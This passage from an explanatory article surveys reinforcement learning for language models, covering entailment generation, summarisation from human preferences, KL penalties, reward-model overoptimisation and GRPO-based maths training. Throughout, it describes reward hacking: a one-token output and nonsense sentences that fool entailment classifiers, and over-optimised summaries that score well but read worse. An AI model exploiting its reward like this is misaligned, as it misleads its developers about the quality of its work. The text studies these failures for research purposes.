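This is essentially Guo and colleagues' multi-step loss applied only to the first token, with log p measured relative to the starting model. The levels of the logits now matter only in the first state. Yuan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B this way and tested it on six mathematics benchmarks. Its average score was 1.3 percentage points higher than with GRPO, a widely used policy gradient method whose baseline is the average reward of several answers to the same question. Their approach also did better than PPO, an older method that usually trains a separate value network, and used 22.5% less training time and 33% less memory.

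Clavier and colleagues address the levels in every state. They observe that if the reward is always zero, the starting model is already optimal and training should not change it, yet the earlier kind of loss is nonzero and does change it. Their loss subtracts the starting model's V from the current model's V at each token, so the model learns only the difference due to the reward. *Random Policy Valuation is Enough for LLM Reasoning with Verifiable Rewards*, another 2025 paper, reports that using log probabilities directly as Q-values was unstable, so its method also learns changes relative to the previous policy.

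Clavier and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on a fixed set of scored responses. Their method matched one that needs responses in pairs, and outperformed it on tasks with several rounds of tool use, where the model receives rewards along the way. They did not test training on fresh samples, which had made a large difference for the prompt-writing model.

*Bellman-Consistent Trajectory RL for LLM Arithmetic Reasoning* (Li, 2026) extends the method of Yuan and colleagues by sampling several answers to each problem and subtracting from each answer's error the average error of the others. V(s₁) is the same for every answer, so the subtraction cancels it and removes the last arbitrary level. Li keeps a small weight on the original loss. Li also reuses failures. If the model is asked to combine some numbers to make 24 and makes 23, its attempt becomes a correct solution to the problem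 of making 23. On Countdown, a puzzle of this kind, the subtraction raised pass@16 from 74% to 84% but pass@1 only from 55% to 56%. Reusing failures then raised pass@1 to 64%. Countdown was the only task tested, so these gains may not carry over to others.

Value-based methods remain a minority approach. Yuan and colleagues attribute this to developers' doubts that training a network on its own changing estimates can be stable at the scale of a large language model. Their explanation is more convincing than that of the survey *Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Models* (2025), which is that estimating a value for every possible output is impossible. That is a good argument against a table of whole texts, but a language model already computes a number for every possible next token.

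## Entailment generation: better output than the half-wrong training data

Guo and colleagues first tested soft Q-learning on entailment generation, using training data in which about half of the examples were wrong. In this task, a model receives a sentence, called the premise, and has to write another that must be true if the premise is. If the premise is "Sophie is walking a dog outside her house", then "Sophie is outdoor" is a correct answer and "Sophie is inside her house" is not.

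### Captions that people wrote to be false

Guo and colleagues took the task from Pasunuru and Bansal (2017), who used it in *Multi-Task Video Captioning with Video and Entailment Generation* to help a model describe videos. A good caption follows from a video much as an entailed sentence follows from a premise, so Pasunuru and Bansal trained one model on both tasks and found that each helped the other. Kolesnyk, Rocktäschel and Riedel (2016) had proposed entailment generation about a year earlier in *Generating Natural Language Inference Chains*.

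All three groups used the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI), described in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015). About 2,500 crowd workers saw the captions of photos, but not the photos. For each caption, a worker wrote one sentence that was definitely true of the photo, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. For the caption "Two dogs are running through a field", the instructions gave the examples "There are animals outdoors", "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" and "The pets are sitting on a couch". The corpus has 570,152 pairs of sentences. A tenth of the pairs each got labels from four more workers, and the majority label matched the label the writer had intended 91% of the time.

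With most datasets, someone has to hunt for the errors, as Kang and Hashimoto did with headlines. In SNLI, two-thirds of the sentences are deliberately wrong answers to the entailment task, and each has a label. New sentences are also easy to score, because researchers have trained classifiers on SNLI to predict the label of any pair. Such a classifier compares the output with the premise, not with a reference, so a model can score higher than the people who wrote the references. (The same kind of classifier can reward a summary for staying true to its article.)

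### Training on the mixture

Guo and colleagues drew 50,000 pairs from SNLI so that the average entailment probability was 50%. More than two-fifths of the pairs had a probability below 20%, so the rest averaged at least 70%. This mixture is better than SNLI as a whole, where only a third of the sentences follow from their premises. But a model trained to imitate these pairs gets no information about which sentences the workers meant to be true.

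Nobody would need to train on such a mixture, since the labels identify more than 180,000 correct pairs. Kolesnyk and colleagues trained on those alone and judged 82% of 100 outputs to be correct. The errors included changing a yellow disc to red and describing a gymnast training on the bars as "in a bar". The experiment with hidden labels represents tasks where the data are just as bad but unlabelled.

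The reward was the sum of three equally weighted scores. The first was a classifier's probability that the premise entails the output. The second was the output's log-likelihood under GPT-2, to encourage fluent English. To discourage trivial outputs, Guo and colleagues added a third score, BLEU measured against the premise instead of a reference.

Guo and colleagues compared soft Q-learning with several other ways of training the same tiny network, including GOLD and a policy gradient method that started from the model trained by imitation. Another baseline used the reward only to filter the training pairs, then trained the network to imitate those that passed. Guo and colleagues report that this did better than imitating every pair, but they show the results only in graphs. Filtering inherits the classifier's errors only on sentences that people wrote. A model trained by RL can write new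 sentences that the classifier gets wrong, and the reward will then reinforce them.

The main results come from beam search on premises from the test set:

| Training | Average entailment probability | Share classified as entailed | Perplexity | Word variety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 75.9% | 80.2% | 5.45 | 5.42 |
| GOLD | 76.0% | 79.9% | 5.50 | 5.49 |
| Imitation, then policy gradient | 89.7% | 94.1% | 6.31 | 5.20 |
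| Soft Q-learning | 91.6% | 96.2% | 8.42 | 5.58 |
| Soft Q-learning, single-step loss only | 89.9% | 94.8% | 214.42 | 0 |

Perplexity here measures how unpredictable the output is to a GPT-2 model adapted to the same kind of text, so lower is better. Word variety is the entropy of the words across all outputs, which is higher when a model uses many different words.

If the classifier is accurate, soft Q-learning easily beats its average training example, by 92% to 50%. That average is easy to beat because so many of the examples are deliberately false. A harder test would compare the model's output with only the sentences that workers wrote to be true.

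### How much of the gain came from the reward

The model trained only by imitation, without a reward, also produces better output than its training data. Its outputs have an average entailment probability of 76%, compared with 50% for the training sentences. Imitation with beam search therefore accounts for 26 of the 42 points between the training data and soft Q-learning.

This is probably the same effect as in chess, where a low temperature favored the most popular move. Given a caption about a golfer, many workers who want a true sentence will write something close to "a man is playing golf". Workers who want a false one might write that he is swimming, cooking or asleep. Wrong sentences can therefore make up half of the data even if none of them is the most probable sentence.

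Shorter sentences are also more likely to be entailed. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) found in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* that 60% of the entailed sentences in SNLI have seven tokens or fewer, while the median for sentences that might be true is nine. About half of the sentences with five tokens or fewer are entailed, compared with a third of the whole corpus. Beam search tends to favour short outputs, so it leans towards entailed sentences even before any reward is used.

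Reward training then raises the share of outputs classified as entailed from 80.2% to 96.2%, and the policy gradient method gains 14 of those 16 points. GOLD gains none, which Guo and colleagues attribute to its dependence on the training data. Whether a model gets an outside reward for its own sentences seems to matter much more than which algorithm applies the reward.

Soft Q-learning still has some advantages. Its training can start from random weights, and its outputs use more varied words than the policy gradient model's. When Guo and colleagues varied the randomness of sampling, soft Q-learning had the best combinations of entailment and diversity. But its higher perplexity suggests less natural English, so the choice depends on how much fluency matters.

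Another of their experiments works as a rough control, because its training data were clean. The task was to turn a list of facts about a restaurant into a description, and the reward was BLEU against human-written descriptions:

| Training | BLEU, validation data | BLEU, test data |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 45.67 | 41.75 |
| Policy gradient from random weights | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Soft Q-learning from random weights | 47.04 | 41.70 |

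Policy gradient training that started from the imitator scored 49.08 on the validation data, but its lead on the test data was only about half a point. Guo and colleagues chose each method's settings using the validation data, which may explain why the gains mostly disappeared. They also multiplied the reward by factors from 1 to 1,000. Soft Q-learning performed well across this range, while the policy gradient method tended to collapse when the factor was poorly chosen.

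When the references are good and the reward measures only similarity to them, soft Q-learning performs about as well as imitation. Its gains on entailment must therefore come mostly from the classifier, which provides information missing from the mixed data about which outputs are correct. The control is imperfect because it changes the task and the reward as well as the quality of the data. A better control would train both methods on SNLI's correct pairs, keep the entailment reward, and measure how much of the 16-point gap remained.

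### A single token that passed 95% of the time

If the gains come from the classifier, they depend on how accurate it is. Guo and colleagues used the same classifier to reward the models and to grade them, and the last row of the entailment table shows how badly this can go wrong. The model trained on the single-step loss wrote only one token, and its variety score of zero means that it wrote the same token for every premise. The classifier still labelled this output as entailed 94.8% of the time, slightly more often than the policy gradient model's full sentences.

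Guo and colleagues present this row as evidence for the multi-step loss. It is also evidence against using the entailment rate to measure success, since the one-token model would rank second on that rate alone. Its perplexity of 214 reveals the problem, but a less extreme way of fooling the classifier might not raise perplexity noticeably.

The classifier is accurate on ordinary sentences. *Adversarial NLI* (2019), which introduced the data and training behind it, reports 92.9% accuracy on SNLI, a record at the time. The paper also collected harder examples by asking people to write sentences that would fool strong classifiers. *NOPE* (2021), a paper on a different inference test, reports that the classifier scores 92.6% on SNLI but only 44.4% on the hardest round of those examples. Guessing among the three labels would score about 33%.

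Reward training is more like the second situation. A model trained only by imitation has had no contact with the classifier, so it has no particular tendency to make the mistakes that the classifier misses. A reward-trained model has had its attempts scored repeatedly and has moved towards whatever scored well, whether or not the score was deserved. We therefore can't assume that the classifier's errors affect every row of the table equally. Soft Q-learning's two-point lead over policy gradients is also small next to an error rate of 7% on ordinary human sentences.

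In a separate experiment, Guo and colleagues deliberately searched for such errors. They trained a model to write, without seeing any premise, a sentence that a classifier would label as entailed by as many premises as possible. They used a different classifier, a popular one trained on MultiNLI, a corpus with more varied text than SNLI. Soft Q-learning found the sentence "the person saint-pierre-et-saint-paul is saint-pierre-et-saint-paul", which the classifier labeled as entailed by 97.4% of the test premises. The policy gradient method found "it 's .", which reached 90.5%, and could produce only a small set of different attacks.

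The classifier was arguably right about the longer sentence, since a statement that something is itself is true whatever the premise, but "it 's ." makes no statement. *Trusting RoBERTa over BERT* (2021) gives other reasons to distrust such classifiers. One scored 90.2% on the usual MultiNLI test but 68.2% on simple pairs generated from 194 templates, each testing a particular reasoning skill. The classifier in the main experiment had extra training on adversarial examples and might do better on these pairs, but the one-token result suggests that it has weaknesses of its own.

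The way people wrote the data may explain some of these weaknesses. Gururangan and colleagues trained a simple program to guess the label from the second sentence alone. It was right for 67% of SNLI, while always choosing the most common label would be right for 34%. Vague words such as "animal", "outdoors" and "least" (as in "at least") are signs of an entailed sentence, perhaps because the example in the instructions was "There are animals outdoors". Gururangan and colleagues also tested three leading classifiers from 2016 to 2018, which were 92% to 93% accurate on the pairs that the simple program got right and 69% to 73% accurate on the rest.

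A classifier trained on such data can learn that short, vague sentences are probably entailed, and give too little weight to the premise. A model rewarded by that classifier could then raise its score by imitating the style of entailed sentences, even when its output is false.

An independent judge would show how much of the improvement is real. The best judges would be people who read each premise and output without knowing which model wrote it. Pasunuru and Bansal did this for 300 outputs to compare their own two models. That sample would be more than enough to confirm a difference between 80% and 96%, but reliably telling 94% from 96% would take about 1,700 outputs from each model. Even then, people would disagree on some outputs, since individual workers matched SNLI's majority label only 89% of the time.

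A different model would be a cheaper judge, and the generator would not have learned to exploit its particular errors, although two classifiers trained on the same corpus could share some of them. General language models don't need training on that corpus, but they vary in quality. In *Math Natural Language Inference* (2025), ten of them labelled sentence pairs from mathematical writing with accuracies from 71% to 91%. Checking a sample by hand would still be sensible.

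### True sentences that say very little

Human judges would probably approve of most of soft Q-learning's outputs. Guo and colleagues print fifteen, and nearly all follow from their premises. They are short, averaging 5.4 words. For a premise about a man in a black suit and bow tie playing an instrument in a symphony, the model wrote "a man is playing music". For one about a young woman celebrating a strike in a bowling game, it wrote "a young woman is present".

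Leaving out details is the safest way to write an entailed sentence. If a man in a black shirt is playing golf, then a man is playing golf, and a person is doing something. Each step loses information but cannot introduce an error. An entailment classifier does not score a sentence higher for keeping details, so training a model to maximise that score favours dropping them.

The reward is not the only cause, because models trained to imitate correct pairs also take shortcuts. Pasunuru and Bansal's model reduced a premise about a man on stilts playing a tuba for money to "a man is playing an instrument". When Kolesnyk and colleagues repeatedly fed their model its own outputs, a crowd celebrating a victory and a happy wedding party both ended up as "People are smiling". The workers who wrote SNLI took shortcuts too, and 8.8% of the entailed sentences contain only words from the premise.

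The BLEU term in the reward was supposed to discourage trivial outputs, but it is poorly suited to that. For the premise "a man in a black shirt is playing golf outside", the model wrote "a man is playing golf". All five words are in the premise, but no sequence of four is, so the BLEU score is zero without smoothing. Copying the premise word for word would get the maximum BLEU score and should get nearly the maximum entailment score, because every sentence entails itself. If the fluency score is a total over all the tokens, it discourages such copying by favoring shorter outputs, since each extra word lowers it.

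Training therefore pushes the model toward either vague sentences or copied ones, depending on the scale of each score. None of the three scores measures whether a sentence is both new and informative. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey, observes more generally that every component added to shape a reward gives the model something else to exploit.

A simple measure of an output's informativeness would be the share of other premises that also entail it, with a lower share meaning a more informative output. Suppose that one caption in 500 entails "a man is playing golf" and one in ten entails "a young woman is present". The negative base-2 logarithm of these shares is 9.0 bits for the first sentence and 3.3 for the second. The one-token output would get 0.08 bits and the Saint-Pierre sentence 0.04, because the classifier labels almost every premise as entailing them.

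This measure would reward copying the premise unless overlap were limited, and a classifier that ignores the premise would distort it, so people should do some of the labelling. But it would help to explain the rise from 80% to 96%. If soft Q-learning's sentences carried about as many bits as the imitator's, the model would have become more accurate at the same level of detail, whereas far fewer bits would mean that much of the gain came from less detailed sentences.

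## Summaries trained on human preferences: beating the reference summaries

The entailment reward did not reliably distinguish informative sentences from empty ones. People usually can, so another option is to ask them to compare outputs and train a reward on their choices. Nisan Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI did this for summaries in *Learning to summarize with human feedback* (2020). People preferred the model's summaries to the human-written ones it had learned from.

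### From comparisons to a reward

The data were about 120,000 posts from Reddit, a discussion site, whose authors had each added a "TL;DR" (too long; didn't read), a short summary of their own post. These summaries are the references. Training had four stages:

1. Train a language model on the references with log loss.
2. Show people two summaries of the same post and ask which is better.
3. Train a second model, the reward model, to predict their choices.
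4. Use RL to raise the score that the reward model gives to the first model's summaries.

The reward model reads a post x and a summary, and outputs one number, r. It turns two of these numbers into a prediction using a formula called the Bradley–Terry model:

probability that people prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(x, A) − r(x, B)]))

The reward model's loss is the log loss on the person's choice. If both summaries score the same, the model gives that choice a probability of 50% and the loss is 0.69. If the preferred summary scores 2 points higher, the probability is 88% and the loss is 0.13, but if it scores 2 points lower, the loss is 2.13. The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding 10 to every score would not change it.

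In an earlier project, OpenAI's labellers had often given high ratings to summaries that the researchers thought were average, and the trained models were average too. This time the company hired about 80 contractors, paid them by the hour rather than per comparison, and monitored how often they agreed with the researchers. The RL stage used PPO and a million sampled summaries, and penalised the model for moving away from the imitator. This stage took about 320 GPU-days for the model with 6.7 billion parameters.

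### How often people preferred the model

A model that imitated the references perfectly should win half of its comparisons with them. The largest model trained only to imitate them, with about 12 billion parameters, won 43%. A reward-trained model about a tenth of that size won 61%, and one with 6.7 billion parameters won 70%.

The labellers tended to prefer longer summaries, and the models learned to write the longest ones allowed. When OpenAI controlled for length, the models' win rate against the reference summaries fell from 70% to 65%, so length explains about a quarter of their lead over an even split.

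The models also did well on news articles, although the comparisons and RL had used only Reddit posts. After controlling for length, labellers rated the 6.7-billion-parameter model's news summaries above the human references. But they gave its Reddit summaries a perfect overall score only 45% of the time, and some were inaccurate.

### How hard the references were to beat

Reddit users wrote the reference summaries for their own long posts, so beating them is not very impressive. One reference, for a post by a 28-year-old who wants to take up gymnastics, ends "Is it too late for me to be a gymnaste?!" A model's summary has correct spelling but illogically asks whether it is too late "given I live in San Jose CA".

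OpenAI concedes that the references "are not the highest possible quality" and that its models have probably not reached human level. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, made the same point in a LessWrong thread, *Learning to Summarize with Human Feedback* (2020). In the same thread, the blogger nostalgebraist worried that the evaluation favored models tuned to the judges' taste, because as far as he could tell, the people who judged the final summaries were the same people whose choices had trained the reward model.

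Comparing a model's summaries with its reference summaries is the right way to test whether it can beat them, though it is a weak test of whether the model can match a careful human writer.

The reward-trained model had more data than the model trained only by imitation, because it also learned from the labellers' comparisons. It may have written better summaries than the reference summaries without exceeding what the labellers knew about good summaries. The missing control is a model trained by imitation on better summaries, bought with the money spent on comparisons. OpenAI did not run this control because of the cost.

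Whole novels were much harder to summarise. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), Wu, Ouyang and colleagues trained a model to summarise short sections of a book and then summarise those summaries. Its summaries matched the quality of human-written ones for about 5% of books.

### What the KL penalty does

The reward model has learned from a limited range of summaries, so its scores are less trustworthy for text unlike those. The penalty is meant to keep the model near text that the reward model can judge. For a given post, training maximises

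average of r(y) − β × KL(p, p₀)

where p is the model in training, p₀ is the starting model and β sets the size of the penalty. This divergence runs in the opposite direction to the one in the section on headlines. Log loss punishes a model without limit for ruling out something that people write, whereas this penalty punishes it without limit for writing something that the starting model has ruled out.

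The best possible p has a simple formula, and *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) includes a short proof. Written as a sum over all outputs, the objective is

sum of p(y) × [r(y) − β log(p(y)/p₀(y))]

Moving the reward inside the logarithm gives

−β × sum of p(y) × log[p(y) / (p₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β))]

Let Z be the sum of p₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β) over all outputs, and define

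p*(y) = p₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

These probabilities add up to 1, and the objective becomes

β log Z − β × KL(p, p*)

The first term does not depend on p. The divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when p equals p*, so p* is the unique optimum. Korbak and colleagues interpret this as Bayesian inference, with the starting model as the prior and the reward as the evidence.

In the 70/30 example, with rewards of 1 and 0 and β = 0.5, the right answer's weight is 0.7 × e², or 5.17, and the wrong answer's is 0.3. The right answer therefore ends up with a probability of 5.17/5.47, or 0.945. Other starting points give different results:

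| Starting probability of the right answer | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 94.5% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 30% | 76.0% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| One in a million | 0.0007% | 2.2% | 99.8% |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An output with zero starting probability stays at zero whatever its reward, because zero times any finite number is zero. A softmax can only approach zero probability, but an answer that starts at one in a million still stays rare unless the penalty is very small.

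### When the score rises and the summaries get worse

A small β lets the model find good outputs that the imitator rarely writes, but it does the same for bad outputs that the reward model overrates. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) illustrates this with three outputs. Their starting probabilities are 49%, 49% and 2%, and their true qualities are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The reward is 60% true quality and 40% an irrelevant score. If the irrelevant score is 1 for the rare output and 0 for the other two, the formula for p* gives:

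| β | Probability of the rare, bad output | Average reward | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 2% | 0.45 | 0.74 |
| 0.2 | 5% | 0.49 | 0.79 |
| 0.1 | 9% | 0.53 | 0.82 |
| 0.05 | 23% | 0.56 | 0.78 |
| 0.02 | 86% | 0.63 | 0.47 |

The reward correctly ranks the two common outputs, so weak optimisation helps. Someone who tested the reward on samples from the starting model would see its mistake in only one of every 50 outputs.

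OpenAI observed this pattern when it trained models with different values of β and asked its labellers to evaluate them. The summaries improved at first, and the best had about the same predicted reward as the 99th percentile of the references. With further optimisation, the predicted reward kept rising but people liked the summaries less. For the gymnastics post, an over-optimised model produced "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons", followed by a demand to change a policy that the post never mentions.

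### Measuring over-optimisation

Plotting this decline precisely would take very many human judgements. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the human judges with a reward model of 6 billion parameters and treated its scores as the truth. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses to general instructions, and they used 90,000 of them to train smaller reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model against each smaller reward model and tracked the score the large reward model gave its responses.

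They tried RL and also best-of-n sampling, which generates n responses and keeps the one with the highest reward. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. The true score, measured from the starting model's average, followed

best-of-n: d × (a − b × d)

RL: d × (a − b × log d)

where a and b depend on the reward model. The a term describes the early gain and the b term the later loss. By these formulas, the best-of-n score peaks at d = a/2b and is back where it started at twice that distance. The RL score takes 2.7 times its peak distance to lose all its gains. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to 60,000.

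Larger reward models had a smaller b, so they could withstand more optimisation. More comparisons also helped, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 were hardly better than chance. A language model with 6 billion parameters reached its peak at almost the same divergence as one with 1.2 billion.

The widely used KL penalty did not raise models' true scores at any given divergence, so it had much the same effect as stopping training early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may be sensitive to their training settings.

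They also explain why random errors in the reward cannot account for the decline. If the reward is the true score plus independent noise, and both follow a bell curve, choosing outputs with higher rewards still raises the true score on average, though by less than the reward suggests. For the true score to fall, the reward must be systematically wrong on unusual outputs. For instance, a reward model might learn to prefer longer answers from examples where longer answers are better, and then favour answers far longer than any of those examples.

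In this setup, the large reward model's labels are correct by definition, which leaves out an important source of error. Human labellers can prefer a summary that only looks accurate, and even perfect agreement with them would not fix that.

### What later work has changed

One response was to drop the separate reward model. Rearranging the formula for p* gives r(y) = β log(p*(y)/p₀(y)) + β log Z, and Z cancels when we subtract one summary's reward from another's. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) therefore puts the language model's probabilities into the Bradley–Terry loss and trains on the comparisons directly. This removes a training stage, but overoptimisation still occurs. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that Gao and colleagues' RL formula also fitted the win rates, as judged by GPT-4, of models trained with such methods.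 The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that the decline can begin before the first pass through the training data ends.

Another response is to collect new comparisons as the model changes and retrain the reward model on them. Gao and colleagues had predicted that splitting the same total distance into k rounds would add b × d × log k to the final score. The second round would add 0.69 × b × d, the third 0.41 × b × d and the fourth 0.29 × b × d. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) tested repeated rounds in a similar simulation. Over-optimisation diminished, but the improvements began to level off after three rounds. Restarting from the original language model each round was the most robust choice, though it limited how far the model could be optimised.

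Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, ask how much optimisation a given number of comparisons can support. They treat the task as choosing among responses whose true rewards are independent draws from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and nothing is known about the rest. If a fraction p of all responses is relevant to a given prompt, and K is the KL divergence allowed, then

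average gain ≤ σ × √(2 × min[K, log(1 + 2pM)])

The expected maximum of many draws from a bell curve grows only with the square root of the logarithm of their number, so extra data help slowly. If p is 1, going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the limit by about 38%. The formula also suggests that the divergence budget K should grow roughly as log(pM), since a smaller divergence wastes information and a larger one risks over-optimisation.

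The assumption of independent rewards is strong, because a reward model is useful precisely when it can generalize from comparisons of some summaries to others. Even so, the predicted shape explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the gains in experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons labelled by a 70-billion-parameter reward model.

### Rewarding summaries for being true

Preference labels combine accuracy, coverage, style and length into one choice, while an entailment classifier scores only accuracy and needs no new labels. *Multi-Reward Reinforced Summarization with Saliency and Entailment* (Pasunuru and Bansal, 2018) used such a classifier to reward summaries of news articles, combining self-critical training with some log loss to keep the text readable.

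Their classifier estimated whether each generated sentence followed from the reference summary, rather than from the article. They reasoned that whatever follows from the reference also follows from the article. This assumption fails if the reference contains invented facts, and the method also penalises true details that the reference omits. Using the full article had worked less well, probably because the classifier had been trained on short premises.

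They also expected very short sentences to score too well, so they multiplied the reward by the ratio of the summary's length to the reference's. The entailment reward raised the average entailment score only from 27.2% to 29.0%. When they combined it with a reward for including important words, people judged the summaries more relevant than an earlier system's for 55 of 100 articles and less relevant for 34. That comparison cannot separate the effects of the two rewards.

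*Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback* (Roit, Ferret and colleagues, 2023) used a classifier that could handle whole articles, so it needed no reference summaries during RL. The paper used XSum, a collection of BBC articles in which the opening sentence serves as the summary of the rest. The opening often contains facts that appear nowhere else in the article, which makes it a poor summary to imitate.

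Their reward was (1 − α) times the log probability of entailment, minus α times the KL penalty. Because the reward is itself a logarithm, the optimum from earlier becomes

p*(y) ∝ p₀(y) × (probability of entailment)^((1 − α)/α)

With α = 0.1 the exponent is 9, so a summary with a 50% entailment probability gets 1/512 of the weight it would get at 100%. With α = 0.2 the exponent is 4 and the fraction is 1/16. Three people rated each summary of 100 articles, and the table gives the share of "yes" answers for the largest models:

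| Summaries | Passed by classifier | Supported by article, according to people | Covers the main point | Concise | Average length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| References | – | 23.6% | 62.6% | 30.3% | – |
| Imitation | 63.9% | 27.3% | 61.6% | 35.0% | 21.7 |
| Imitation of filtered references | 74.5% | 31.3% | 61.3% | 34.3% | 20.7 |
| RL, α = 0.2 | 83.2% | 39.0% | 70.6% | 45.3% | 20.1 |
| RL, α = 0.1 | 94.7% | 56.6% | 78.0% | 61.0% | 17.7 |

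People were much stricter than the classifier, but they confirmed nearly all of the improvement. From imitation to the strongest RL model, the classifier's figure rose by 31 points and the human figure by 29. The entailment experiment lacked this independent check, which the model passed even though such classifiers have blind spots. The model also beat its references by a wide margin, although few of the references were accurate.

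The classifier could not detect most of the remaining errors. People found unsupported statements in 39 of the 100 summaries by the strongest model, and 28 of those had added a name, number, place or job title. One called Kevin O'Malley the Irish ambassador, a post he had held but the article did not mention. The classifier accepted most of these additions, perhaps because the facts had appeared in its training data.

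Part of the improvement came from omitting details or making them less specific. Roit and colleagues examined 60 summaries whose classification changed during training with α = 0.2, mostly from unsupported to supported. In 27 of them the model had dropped a detail, such as the suspicion on which the police had arrested two people, and in 13 it had replaced a specific phrase with a broader one. Most readers apparently didn't mind, since the shorter summaries also scored higher for covering the main point. But a model with 220 million parameters, trained with the same settings, wrote summaries only half as long as the references. Its starting model was just as small, and may have been too poor at distinguishing good summaries from bad ones for the KL penalty to prevent this.

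Training on human preferences had made summaries longer. On Reddit posts, OpenAI's model averaged 37.1 tokens, compared with 27.7 for Roit and colleagues' imitator and 26.6 for their entailment-trained model. Their classifier judged 94.6% of the OpenAI model's summaries to be supported by the post, compared with 94.1% of the imitator's and 99.4% of the entailment-trained model's. A separate metric based on question answering, not used in training, also put the entailment-trained model about 3 points ahead of the other two. Roit and colleagues compared the models only with automatic metrics, so the results do not show whether readers would give up ten tokens of detail for the extra accuracy.

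## Mathematics with checkable answers: more reliable or more able?

An answer key leaves less room for error in scoring than a reward model trained on people's preferences. If a mathematics problem has the answer 73, a program can check whether the model's final answer is 73. Researchers call training on such checks reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The verifier is an answer key for mathematics and a set of tests for programming. The reward is usually 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, regardless of the reasoning that led to the answer.

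RLVR has made models far more accurate on the first attempt. Since 2025, researchers have disagreed about whether it also lets them solve problems that the starting model could not.

### How GRPO compares answers to the same question

Most RLVR uses group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) or a close variant. The Chinese AI company DeepSeek introduced the method in 2024 and made it famous with *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The model writes several answers to one question, and each answer gets a score called its advantage:

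advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training makes every token of an answer more probable if the advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative. GRPO uses the group's mean reward as the baseline, so it doesn't need PPO's value network, which is usually about as large as the language model.

Suppose the model answers a question four times:

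| Right answers | Mean reward | Standard deviation | Advantage if right | Advantage if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 4 | 0 | 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 of 4 | 0.25 | 0.43 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 2 of 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | +1 | −1 |
| 3 of 4 | 0.75 | 0.43 | +0.58 | −1.73 |
| 4 of 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | – |

If all four answers are wrong, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. (The formula would otherwise divide zero by zero, so programs add a tiny constant to the denominator.) The question then contributes nothing to the reward gradient, so the model does not learn to avoid the four approaches that failed. The same happens when all four answers are right, but then there is little left to learn.

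Hard questions usually end up in the first row. If a model solves a question 1% of the time, four attempts all fail 96% of the time, and sixteen all fail 85%.

GRPO also limits how much one batch of answers can change the model. It divides an answer's current probability by its probability when the model generated it, and stops pushing this ratio further once it leaves a set range. The original version also includes the KL penalty described under summarisation, though many later versions drop it.

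### DeepSeek-R1-Zero: no solutions to imitate

Before 2025, developers usually taught models to reason by first having them imitate worked solutions. *DeepSeek-R1* argues that this caps a model at the level of the people who wrote the solutions, and that human solutions often leave out useful steps such as checking one's work. To avoid this, DeepSeek applied GRPO directly to DeepSeek-V3-Base, an ordinary language model with 671 billion parameters, sampling 16 answers per question. It called the result DeepSeek-R1-Zero.

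Half the reward was for a right answer, or a program that passed its tests, and half was for putting the reasoning and the answer in the requested format. DeepSeek did not use a trained reward model because it had seen models game such rewards in large training runs.

Over 10,400 training steps, accuracy on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, well above the average human competitor. Taking a vote among several answers raised accuracy to 86.7%. The model's answers also became much longer. It checked its work and tried alternative methods more often, although neither was part of the reward criteria.

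R1-Zero may not have invented this way of reasoning, because it had already imitated plenty of reasoning before RL, though it was given no special set of solutions to imitate. *DeepSeek-R1* acknowledges that the starting model was trained on a great deal of mathematics and code, including web pages with answers written by OpenAI's models. The paper suggests that this training let the model produce plausible solutions, from which RL could pick out the good ones.

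The AIME scores do not show whether R1-Zero could solve new problems either. If the starting model had solved every problem 15.6% of the time, nine attempts at each would have been enough to solve 78% of them. Its real success rates must have varied between problems, so it would have needed more than nine attempts, but the scores don't show how many.

DeepSeek did use imitation for the model it released to the public, because R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and mixed English with Chinese. After imitating thousands of more readable examples, the model scored only 59.0% on AIME. RL then raised this to 74.0%, and the finished DeepSeek-R1 reached 79.8%, about the same as R1-Zero.

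### Starting models catch up when they get more attempts

Yue and colleagues tested for new abilities by giving models many attempts at each problem. They compared open Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 models of 7 to 32 billion parameters with versions that other researchers had trained using GRPO on school and competition mathematics. Both versions received the same prompt, with no worked examples, and could write up to 16,384 tokens. Each had 128 attempts per problem on most of the six mathematics benchmarks and 1,024 on the hardest.

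The RL-trained models were better on the first attempt, but the starting models overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of quantitative reasoning questions, the 32-billion-parameter starting model led by about 9 percentage points at 128 attempts. Two stronger RL-trained models led by nearly 30 points on the first attempt on AIME 2024, and their starting models also overtook them with more attempts. Yue and colleagues saw the same pattern in programming and in mathematics problems with pictures.

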